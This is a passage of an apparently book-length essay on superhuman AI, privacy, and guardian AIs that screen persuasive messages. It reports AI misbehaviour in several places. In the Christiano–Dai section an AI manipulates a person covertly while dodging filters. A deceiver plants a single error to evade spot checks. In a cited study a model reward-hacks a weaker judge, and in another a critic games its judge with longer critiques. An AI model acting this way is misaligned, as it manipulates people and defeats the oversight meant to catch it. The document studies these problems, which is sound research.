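Most privacy law would not help the teacher, because it controls how organisations collect and handle data. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) describes how the main threat to privacy has changed. From the 1960s, people worried about intruders stealing confidential records. In the 1990s they began to worry about anonymous records too, after Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data that the state had released without names. Since about 2010 the larger threat has been prediction,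 which requires neither stealing records nor identifying the people in anonymous ones.

For example, some Facebook users state their sexual orientation. A company can train a model to find patterns that link those statements to the pages the same users "like", then apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately left the question blank. The company can delete all the names before training, because the patterns don't depend on them. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, doesn't cover anonymous data, and Mühlhoff argues that this exempts trained models too. People who agree to share their data are therefore partly deciding for others. A model can infer the teacher's illness from patterns in how thousands of other people wrote as they became ill.

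Small clues also reveal more when combined. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) tests how much an AI can infer about someone from their public posts, using ordinary tools such as web and map searches. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers personal details such as age, income and occupation and shows which posts it relied on. Removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number of posts at random. Such a tool could help people delete only the posts that reveal such details, but a superhuman mind might find other clues in the posts that remain.

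### Rules about inference

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) call inferences "economy class" personal data under the GDPR, because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them. They argue that the European Court of Justice has limited data protection law mainly to checking input data rather than the conclusions drawn from it.

They propose a right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, explain why the inferences are acceptable and relevant for its purpose, and show that its data and methods are reliable. People could later challenge any inference they thought unreasonable.

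An insurer might struggle to justify judging someone's health from a gardening column. But a superhuman mind could easily pass the reliability test, and an accurate inference exposes the teacher more than a bad guess does. His protection would have to depend mostly on weighing the damage to his privacy against the expected benefit. Wachter and Mittelstadt sensibly don't want organisations to do that weighing alone.

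Under Mühlhoff's stricter proposal, predicting personal information about people without their knowledge or against their will violates their predictive privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment. Even an accurate prediction can be a violation. Smokers as a group get cancer more often, but treating one smoker as a future cancer patient relies on a guess about that person. Mühlhoff also wants to protect the whole community from the predictive power of large organisations, and to put that power under democratic control before anyone misuses it.

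This emphasis on power suits superhuman minds. Bank managers have long judged borrowers by stereotypes, but one system can now judge millions of people at almost no extra cost. But Mühlhoff's definition depends on the possibility of unequal treatment, so a mind that reliably kept its conclusions to itself and treated the teacher like everyone else might not violate his predictive privacy.

### How well can AI predict a person?

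Current systems predict people fairly well, but their accuracy figures measure very different things. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers tested it on participants left out of the training, measuring how much probability it gave to each choice a person made, given that person's earlier choices. Its score is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models.

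Centaur did better than those models in all but one experiment, and it predicted choices in kinds of experiment it had not seen. But Binz and colleagues note that their data lack information about individual differences, such as age and personality. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. If so, it could predict what the teacher will choose without revealing what he is thinking.

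In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each, and the participants also answered surveys. A language model then read what each person had said and predicted their answers to other questions.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these simulations scored 0.86 in early results. A score of 1 would mean that a simulation matched people's answers as well as they matched their own two weeks later. But simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and gender, scored 0.74. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported how often each method predicted the exact survey answer.

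| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best measure of how well a simulation predicts an individual is how much it improves on always guessing the most common answer. The simulation that used interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. The answer appeared in the interviews for only about one question in ten, but the model had some basis for inferring it for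 about four in ten. In games played for real money, however, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more sceptical about such simulations. One of their four datasets contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from this dataset are 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the human benchmark. But Ahn and colleagues found that in all four datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question was more accurate than using the language models. The models recovered only about a tenth of people's stable, question-specific differences from the average, such as liking jazz but not cilantro.

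Using the same records, a simple statistical method explained about 15% of the variation between individuals, compared with 5% for the language model, because it could also learn from other participants' answers. This supports Mühlhoff's point that other people's data can expose you, and it suggests that a more capable mind could learn more from what people have already revealed. But about 39% of the variation was noise that changed when people answered again weeks later, so even a mind with perfect knowledge of their settled opinions would not have predicted it.

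Park and colleagues' newer simulations were clearly more accurate than predicting that everyone would give the most common answer. They used a different model, different questions and long interviews, so it's hard to say which change caused the improvement. None of this research comes close to reading someone's inner thoughts, but a superhuman companion would have years of conversation to learn from.

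### Rights over the brain

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "brain activity and information derived from it", in the translation given by ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*. Guido Girardi, who had proposed the amendment as a senator, later tested it in court against Emotiv, an American company whose headset he had bought. The headset records electrical activity in the brain. According to a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, *Rol N° 105.065-2023 Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), his free licence didn't let him export his own recordings from the company's system. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase his data, a ruling Context called the first of its kind.

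The amendment covers inferences, but apparently only those drawn from brain activity. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* argues that it is unclear whether even these are protected when used outside medicine. The teacher's column is not brain data. If it counted as brain data because everything he writes derives from his brain activity, the constitution would protect every remark anyone makes.

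UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that it is not legally binding. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) describes it as protecting both neural data and information that could reveal mental states. That sounds broader than Chile's amendment and might cover eye movements, for example. But the recommendation concerns neurotechnology, so it probably doesn't cover a mind that needs only a newspaper to make its predictions.

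An ordinary consumer privacy law in California comes closer to covering the teacher's problem. Mühlhoff notes that the law defines personal information to include inferences about someone's attitudes, psychological trends and intelligence when a business uses them to build a profile. Those inferences don't have to come from brain data.

### Four possible rules

A government that wanted to protect the teacher could forbid superhuman minds from collecting his data, building a model of him, using that model to influence him, or telling anyone what they had learned.

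A ban on collecting data would work best for brain recordings and private diaries, which a mind can't easily obtain without someone's help, but it would do nothing about a published column. Exempting data that people agree to share would also be risky, because they can't know what later minds will infer from it. Park and colleagues took unusual care over this, warning participants that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and promising that for 25 years they would honour requests to remove data. Someone who had confided in a superhuman companion for years might find it much harder to withdraw.

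If a mind can violate your privacy just by thinking about you, only a ban on the predictive model itself would prevent the violation. In a talk announced by CAIML (2023), a research centre in Vienna, Mühlhoff called trained models "the biggest blind spot". Inspectors could find and delete a company's model if it were a separate file, but a superhuman mind's understanding of one person might be mixed up with everything else it knows, which would make it harder to delete.

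Such a ban would also deprive people of the benefits of being understood. A tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a doctor may have to guess what a patient is too embarrassed to mention. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both a privacy risk and central to personalizing AI assistants. Mühlhoff cites medical researchers who used people's Facebook data to predict conditions such as depression and diabetes. A mind that spotted the teacher's dementia early could urge him to see a doctor while he could still plan for it.

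The ban would restrict the digital mind's freedom of thought too. People constantly guess about one another's health and marriages, and punishing them for it would be oppressive. A superhuman mind might notice the teacher's decline as involuntarily as a neighbour notices a limp. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of thought, like freedom of speech, needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, but they don't work out how much. The case for a limit seems strongest when a mind deliberately studies someone in detail for a purpose that person would reject.

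A ban on using the model to influence people would still let the mind think freely. Tailoring arguments to individuals has added little to AI's persuasiveness so far, but a much better model of each listener could change that. The ban would be hard to write because every considerate reply draws on some understanding of the listener. A doctor who breaks bad news gently, for example, uses that understanding to influence how the patient feels. The ban would have to let a mind use its model to explain things clearly, but not to steer someone towards a decision the mind wanted. It should also cover decisions about people, such as what an insurer charges them, or it would miss the unequal treatment that worries Mühlhoff.

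A ban on disclosure would resemble the confidentiality that doctors owe their patients. The mind could know about the teacher's marriage but could not tell his wife or a newspaper. The law would have to specify whether telling a copy of itself counts as disclosure, because otherwise a million copies could soon share the secret. It would also have to specify whether the mind may tell the teacher about his own dementia. Some people would want to know at once and others would rather not, so the mind could ask people in advance what kinds of discovery they want to hear about.

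The best general rule seems to be confidentiality and a ban on exploitative use. It would let a superhuman doctor help the teacher while keeping the teacher's marriage private. But the teacher would still live beside a mind that knew far more about him than he knew about it. The taboo that Banks's *Grey Area* broke would not change this, because it forbids reading minds but allows guessing what is in them.

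### An inspector that forgets

Checking whether a mind had misused what it knew could expose the same secrets to the inspectors. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. Its source code could be public so that everyone concerned could verify how it works. It would have full access to a private computer and report whether anything criminal was happening there. It would then discard its memories of the inspection, whereas a human inspector could only promise to keep them secret.

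The law would have to limit what the inspector could report. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so a government that could ask anything could extract the teacher's secrets one answer at a time. A fixed question, such as whether the mind had used its model of anyone to get their money, would reveal much less.

People would also need to know that the computer was running the published code and that nobody had kept a copy of the inspector's memories. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between rivals. If the more capable side builds the bot, it might hide a flaw that the other side can't find, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could build it and the more capable side could check it. Humans could build the inspector on the same principle, but only if they could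 make one that could understand a superhuman mind.

The inspector also makes it harder to believe that thinking alone violates privacy. During an inspection, it could learn everything the superhuman mind knows about the teacher. If knowing his secrets is already a violation, the inspector commits one too. If the inspection is acceptable because the inspector forgets them, the harm must come mainly from keeping or using the knowledge. The law could then let superhuman minds understand people as long as they forgot what they had learned, with an exception for patients who wanted their doctor to remember them.

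### Could the model be a person?

Forgetting would not be harmless if the mind's model of the teacher were conscious. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a computer running the right kind of program could be conscious, and that a sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain would be. An AI might therefore create conscious beings inside its mind and mistreat them. They call this "mind crime" and accept that preventing it may require monitoring an AI's private thoughts. In their view, a digital actor may play a character in pain unless the performance creates a character who really suffers.

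Good intentions would not remove the danger. Suppose a superhuman mind wants to tell the teacher about his dementia as kindly as possible. It simulates the conversation 10,000 times with different wording and chooses the version that upsets him least. If those simulations are conscious, 10,000 people have received the diagnosis, and each stopped existing soon afterwards. Even if the real teacher agreed to be modelled, he could not consent on their behalf.

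Today's simulations of people are probably far from conscious. Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of an interview with a person and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. People can similarly predict what a friend will order for dinner without recreating the friend's hunger. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires a lot of computation. But a superhuman mind might predict someone better by reproducing more of what happens in their head, and there is no agreed test for whether such a simulation would be conscious.

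It might therefore be wise to limit how closely a mind may simulate a person, even if it never uses or reveals the results. This would restrict the mind's freedom of thought, but preventing a conscious being from suffering is a stronger reason for the limit than protecting the teacher's privacy. An inspector could look for such simulations, but if it found one, the authorities could not simply delete the simulation, because that might kill the simulated person whom the limit is meant to protect.

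## Could trusted intermediaries filter what superhuman minds say?

A guardian AI could protect someone by using a detailed model of them, similar to one a superhuman mind could use to manipulate them. It would read each message before the person did and predict its effect. For this to work, the guardian would have to recognise manipulation by a mind that may be cleverer than it is, and people would need good reason to trust it.

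### What a guardian would do with a message

Suppose the woman deciding whether to support the dam has a guardian, and a superhuman mind that wants the dam built writes to her. The guardian could block a false claim that she must sign a petition by midnight. It could pass on accurate figures about floods with a note that the mind probably chose the subject because floods frighten her. If guardians shared information about the messages they screened, hers could add that her unemployed neighbours had received messages about construction jobs instead.

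The guardian could also restate the message for the person it protects. Instead of a vivid story about a drowning family, she might read that the dam would cut the yearly chance of a flood on her street from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200.

Or it could supply evidence that the message left out, such as the farmland the dam would flood. This matters most when every statement in the message is true, because the guardian then has no error to correct. It is also the hardest of these jobs, because the guardian has to know about the farmland or think to look for it.

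### Dai and Christiano on filtering

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, argued about such filters in the comments on Christiano's story about a future in which AI goes wrong. Christiano imagined automated systems that would read most of his messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Dai asked how they would handle an attacker who told an AI to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, to convert him to some religion or moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends. The AI would also try to avoid setting off the filter, so its messages would look like ordinary conversation.

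Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. An attacker might write a thousand drafts and send the one it expects to work best, but to choose, it has to predict how each draft would affect the reader. An equally capable guardian can make the same prediction about the draft that arrives. The guardian can then explain the mistake the reader is about to make or, if the message is a threat, help the reader stick to their own policy on threats.

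He supported this with a simple model. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection, X′ the judgement they actually reach, and X″ the guardian's best estimate of X after seeing X′. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well. If the guardian knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot predictably push X″ in any direction.

To see why, suppose the woman rates the dam out of 100. Her guardian estimates that she would say 45 on reflection, and would also say 45 today if left alone. It knows the flood message adds 20 points to people's ratings, whatever the dam's merits. If she reads the message and says 65, the guardian subtracts the 20 and keeps its estimate at 45. If she says 75, she may have a good reason of her own for the extra 10, so the guardian raises its estimate a little. If she says 55, it lowers its estimate. The attacker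 can't know in advance whether the estimate will rise, fall or stay the same, because if it could, the guardian would know too and would already have adjusted.

This protects less than it seems to. The guardian's estimate stays at 45, but the woman's has moved to 65. A guardian that invests her money can act on its own estimate, but in a referendum she votes on hers, so there the guardian would have to correct the message before she read it or change her mind afterwards. Beliefs that are right on average don't prevent steering either. The rational judge in the courtroom example had such beliefs and still convicted twice as many people as were guilty.

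The other complications Christiano listed are that nobody has defined ideal reflection, that an AI that defers to someone should do more than treat their opinion as evidence, and that attackers may know things about other people that the guardian doesn't.

Dai's main objection was that a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument might escape both the reader and the guardian. A guardian can catch a false claim about a medicine by looking it up, but nobody knows which ways of reasoning reliably lead to the truth on questions such as what people owe to animals.

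Christiano replied that repeated manipulation would leave a pattern. If each honest remark were equally likely to favour or oppose a conclusion, all ten remarks in a conversation would favour it only about one time in a thousand. If an attacker drafted eight versions of each remark and sent the most favourable, all ten would favour it 96% of the time, so the guardian would soon grow suspicious.

But the guardian has to know how often honest remarks would favour the conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, an honest friend's remarks might favour it ten times out of ten. Christiano accepted that a version of this problem exists because the guardian never sees the drafts the attacker rejected. He thought it could arise only when the right answer depends on something other people know but the reader and guardian don't, or when the reader wants other people to share in the decision. These cases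 seem to include much of ethics and religion, where people learn a great deal from how others live.

Dai also feared that filters would steer human thought. A filter might learn what Dai would normally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had corrupted him. If he then reached a surprising moral view and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that doing so would make other people's filters more likely to block him. A filter trained on ordinary opinion in 1750 would probably have flagged the first people to call for the abolition of slavery. If the early filters were bad, people might be unable to cooperate on fixing them, because any proposed change could look like another attack.

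Christiano wanted guardians to judge a message by its effect on the reader, not by how suspicious the sender seems. This would avoid punishing people for changing their minds, but guardians would still have to decide which changes in the reader were mistakes. On moral questions, that raises Dai's first objection again.

Christiano's argument is convincing for scams, threats and false statements of fact, provided the guardian is as capable as the attacker. Dai's is convincing for beliefs about religion, morality and much of politics, which most need protection. Even then, a guardian could help. When the superhuman adviser gave the woman six reasons to leave her church, a guardian could have given her the six best reasons to stay, so that her decision depended less on which mind she happened to ask.

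### When the guardian is weaker than the speaker

If the guardian is less capable than the attacker, Christiano's model no longer protects the guardian's estimate. Suppose the guardian thinks the flood message adds 5 points when it adds 20. It will subtract 5 and attribute the other 15 to the woman's own good reasons, so the attacker can push the estimate up at any time. An attacker with a copy of the guardian could also test drafts on it until one got through.

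A guardian as capable as the speaker may still not be enough if the speaker has more time. A mind that has planned a message for a week has an advantage over a guardian that must judge it in a second, though the guardian could hold back anything that wasn't urgent.

Restating messages in plain language gives a weaker guardian some protection against tricks it cannot detect. A message that works because of its exact rhythm or choice of words may stop working once it is restated. But restating won't remove a flaw in the argument itself. If the guardian leaves out whatever it doesn't understand, it may also leave out superhuman minds' best ideas.

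### What a weaker mind can check for itself

A weaker mind can sometimes test a stronger one without understanding how it thinks. For example, someone who can't tell two wines apart can test a friend who says they can by secretly pouring a glass of one, asking which it is, and repeating. A friend who is bluffing will soon guess wrong.

Computer scientists call a test like this an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks random questions until convinced. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives an example that uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if you can rearrange the dots of one, with their lines attached, to produce the other. The prover can easily prove that two graphs are the same by showing which dots match. At the time, nobody knew a general way to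 write a short proof that two graphs differ.

Suppose a superhuman mind claims that two large graphs differ, and a woman with an ordinary computer wants to check. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the steps:

1. She secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. She shuffles its dots at random and sends the result to the mind.
3. The mind says which graph she started with.
4. She rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise plays another round.

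If the graphs differ, the mind can always work out which one she shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely clever mind can only guess. A cheating mind passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. *Lecture 6* (Rubinfeld and de Castro, 2017) points out that she must keep her choices secret in this version, because a mind that could see them would always pass.

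The method also leaves very little room for manipulation. The mind says only "first" or "second", and the woman already knows the right answer each time, so she learns nothing except that the claim is true. Goldreich and colleagues proved that if secure encryption exists, any claim with a short, checkable proof also has an interactive proof that reveals only that the claim is true.

A more general result, IP = PSPACE, shows that an untrusted prover can convince a verifier with limited time of the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Interactive proofs of this kind exist only for these problems. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a set number of moves.

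For mathematics, people can also ask for a proof in a form that lets a simple program check every step, so they don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. By 2026, AIs were writing proofs of difficult theorems in this form. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which can be difficult for claims that began in ordinary language.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the idea to human checkers, who make mistakes. In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the records. If the schedule breaks 20 of its 200 requirements, 29 random checks will miss the problem less than 5% of the time. If it breaks only one, she would need about 600 random checks for the same confidence, so it would be quicker to check every requirement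 once. A clever deceiver would therefore make a single well-placed error. The graph test avoids this weakness because a false claim has a 50% chance of failing each round.

Human error also limits how many checks are useful. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the organiser rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, then with 29 checks she would reject a perfect schedule 44% of the time. The method works best when each check is easy for a person and likely to expose a false claim.

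These methods don't cover most of what people argue about. Zhang and colleagues consider only statements that are definitely true or false and that some procedure could decide. "The dam is worth the loss of the valley" may not be such a statement, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about it. Claims about history are usually true or false, but the evidence is often gone. A superhuman mind could show by calculation when an eclipse crossed the valley, but it could not prove why a priest founded the fever festival if nobody wrote down the reason. A guardian could still demand proof for the parts of an argument that allow it, such as the engineering calculations for the dam, and mark the rest as judgement.

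### Debates between AIs

When no such proof is possible, a weaker judge can listen to two AIs argue for opposite answers. Supporters of debate hope the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes. A guardian that supplied counter-arguments would turn persuasive messages into such debates, so experiments on debate are indirect evidence about how well guardians would work.

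Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others.

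| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people with weighted votes, debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use weaker AIs as guardians without human help.

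Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use tricks such as padding, needless jargon and logical fallacies, without changing the facts of the case. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the tricks, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. But a superhuman persuader could select its words in the same way on a far larger scale.

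*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that a guardian should write notes that are easy to check. It should tell the woman which page of the engineers' report lists the flooded farms, not just that the message is misleading.

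In these experiments, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. If that holds for people, a guardian could often help its user by raising one good objection, without a long argument.

Training adds another difficulty, because AIs can learn to exploit whoever judges them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without an opponent, the AI gradually learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the AI's best accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher.

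But in early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they sometimes stopped the critic from explaining a point properly. A guardian rewarded for convincing its user might learn similar tricks.

Researchers could measure mistakes in all these experiments because they already knew the answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would help someone decide what to value.

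### Who would check the guardian?

An intermediary that reads every message before a person does could influence that person more than any of the minds it filters. Every day for years, it would decide which messages the person saw, how they were worded and which objections came with them. A second intermediary could monitor the first, but it would need monitoring too.

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes how tools meant to protect people could end up persuading them. Technology companies under pressure to fight false news might build systems that reply to posts with "context" and improve them by measuring how well the replies work. Such a system would be close to one trained to persuade people of whatever the authorities believed. Personal assistants might instead learn to give users strong arguments for their own side and weak versions of the other, because users prefer them. In the essay's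 pessimistic scenario, people may need filters to stay sane, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from one another.

A guardian's makers should therefore not reward it for changing its user's opinions or pleasing her. It would be safer to reward it when she makes better forecasts about things that later become known, such as what the dam will cost. This would not train the guardian to handle moral questions, but would give it less reason to manipulate her.

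Few people could examine a guardian themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that chains of trust between people could help. A farmer might trust an agricultural college whose engineers had verified one AI, while a nun trusted a religious university that had verified another. If both AIs were honest and gave the same answer, the farmer and the nun could agree without trusting each other's experts. But someone in each chain must be able to verify an AI, and AIs that can plan strategically are the hardest to verify.

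In another kind of chain, people would check a guardian slightly more capable than themselves, which would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the superhuman minds. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of oversight using four games between AIs. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best in that study for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the AI under oversight grew stronger. Long chains are also fragile. If each link were 95% reliable and failures were independent, a ten-link chain would hold only about 60% of the time. A shorter chain would have fewer links to fail, but a wider gap in ability at each one.

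Competing guardians would reduce the need to trust any single one. The woman could ask guardians from three makers about the dam and look into whatever they disagreed on. Their agreement would mean much less if all three had learned from the same data. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when panels of similar judges discussed a debate. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

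Some of the competition could come from people. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers*, a philosophy paper on how citizens get trustworthy information, argues for having many human intermediaries who challenge one another's claims. It warns that treating AIs as superior intermediaries could harm the human ones. A journalist or village priest would miss errors that a guardian would catch, but might notice something every guardian had learned to ignore.

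Competition could also reward guardians that tell people what they want to hear. Bostrom and Shulman expect that if accurate AIs reject a religion's or movement's core factual claims, some believers will demand AIs built to share their beliefs. They suggest developing trustworthy methods before anyone knows their conclusions. A devout family and an atheist one could then both support an honest guardian, since each would expect it to prove them right. Agreement gets harder once people can guess the conclusions, which is a reason to agree on the methods early.

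### Restating as censorship

A guardian that restates messages could censor them without anyone noticing. Opponents of slavery described conditions on slave ships to make readers angry, and anger was a fitting response to the facts. A guardian that replaced such a description with a table of deaths would remove the emotional appeal and, with it, much of the reader's understanding. A reader knows something is missing if the guardian tells her it blocked a message, but a smooth restatement gives her no sign that anything was removed.

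Guardians should therefore label restatements and keep the originals. The sender could have the right to see the new version and to complain to a human reviewer, who would compare the two. A guardian could also leave the message unchanged and attach a note, restating it only if the wording itself seemed dangerous. But a weaker guardian may not recognise dangerous wording, so it would have to restate, and therefore censor, more than a stronger one would.

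If the filters applied only to messages from superhuman minds, people could still speak to one another freely. But Dai's imaginary attacker used an AI to write in a human's name, and such messages would escape the filters. Filtering all human conversation to catch them would give guardians the control over human thought that Dai feared. A law could instead forbid superhuman minds from writing persuasive messages for people to pass off as their own. Minds that were broadly willing to follow rules would mostly obey it, even when their messages weren't filtered.

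## Should humans be allowed to waive the protections?

A waiver is a person's decision to give up a protection they would otherwise have. Suppose a country requires superhuman minds to speak to humans through guardian AIs, and a forty-year-old biologist wants to give hers up. She hopes to work with a superhuman mind on problems she hasn't been able to understand through filtered explanations, and to become friends with it.

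The case for letting her do this starts from the risks adults may already take, such as climbing dangerous mountains, joining strict religious orders and marrying people their friends distrust. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy* (1983), he argued that this authority covers what enters a person's experience, as well as decisions such as which church to join. On this view, stopping an adult from doing something that harms only herself is like invading a country for its own good. Feinberg thought self-rule would mean little without a right to make mistakes.

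Contact may also bring knowledge and friendship that people can't get in any other way. Bostrom and Shulman think everyone should have the option of "posthuman" paths of development, which would be hard to offer to people who are never allowed to talk freely with a superhuman mind. And if the biologist can never dismiss her guardian, its protection starts to resemble confinement.

The case against letting a person waive the protections is that her wish to do so may itself be a product of influence. Contact with superhuman minds could then give her new motives that remove any wish to return to protection.

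### Can people sign away their freedom?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but he approved of laws that void contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. He argued that a voluntary choice deserves respect partly because it is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. Unlike a worker who can quit, a slave gives no such evidence by staying.

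By this reasoning, a permanent waiver should have no legal force. A waiver that the biologist can cancel at any time looks much better. Each day she doesn't cancel it suggests that she is content, though this is weak evidence if the superhuman mind has removed her wish to cancel.

Feinberg replied by distinguishing freedom, which depends on how many options a person has, from autonomy, the right to decide. People can use their autonomy to trade freedom for something they value more. He imagined Canada's parliament voting unanimously to join the United States. If other countries used threats to stop this, they would preserve Canada's independence but violate its autonomy. Feinberg accepted that people should be allowed to consent even to manipulative treatment that permanently closes some of their options, if their consent is voluntary and fully informed. He rejected manipulation without consent,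 even when its purpose is to give someone more options.

On this view, the biologist may permanently waive her protections, but nobody may force contact on her unwilling neighbour. A principle based only on freedom might not protect the neighbour. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's view that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. If contact gave people more options than it took away, someone could use similar reasoning to justify making it compulsory.

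Sneddon distinguishes making an autonomous choice from being an autonomous person, and argues that society may sometimes limit people's choices to protect their ability to govern themselves. On this view, the biologist could accept large changes in her opinions, but she could not accept contact that would leave her unable to run her own life.

Feinberg also pointed out that a state can refuse to enforce slavery contracts without punishing anyone who chooses to live like a slave. Refusing to recognise waivers would be more restrictive, because law-abiding superhuman minds would keep speaking through the guardian and the biologist could not get unfiltered contact even if she wanted it.

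Paul Christiano has said he is inclined towards "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible. He worries that people will settle on a poor view and have AIs lock it in. He guessed that avoidable failures to think well about values might waste a tenth of the future's potential value, mainly because of lock-in. Wei Dai put the loss from all such failures at more than half, though neither had any way to measure it.

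Such a restriction would let the biologist talk with the superhuman mind but not order it to keep her new opinions fixed. It would be fair only if it also covered permanent refusals. For example, a devout man could not instruct his guardian to hide all evidence against his faith for the rest of his life.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can be fully informed about choices that transform them. In *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human. You can't know what a vampire's life is like until you live one. Becoming one would also change your core preferences, so you would judge the decision by different standards afterwards, and it is unclear which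 judgement should count.

The biologist's colleagues may likewise tell her that unfiltered contact is wonderful. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence, because manipulation could have produced it too.

But Paul thinks having a first child is a similar choice. People can't know beforehand what it will be like, and governments still allow it. The main difference is that a superhuman mind could decide what sort of person it wanted the biologist to become, whereas a baby doesn't plan how its parents will change.

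Paul suggests choosing based on whether we want to discover who we will become, instead of trying to predict whether we will like it. *Transformative Experience*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on this view the discovery has value whether or not the experience is good. This gives the biologist an honest reason to waive the protections. But it would be just as good a reason to become a fanatic, so it can't help a government decide which changes to allow.

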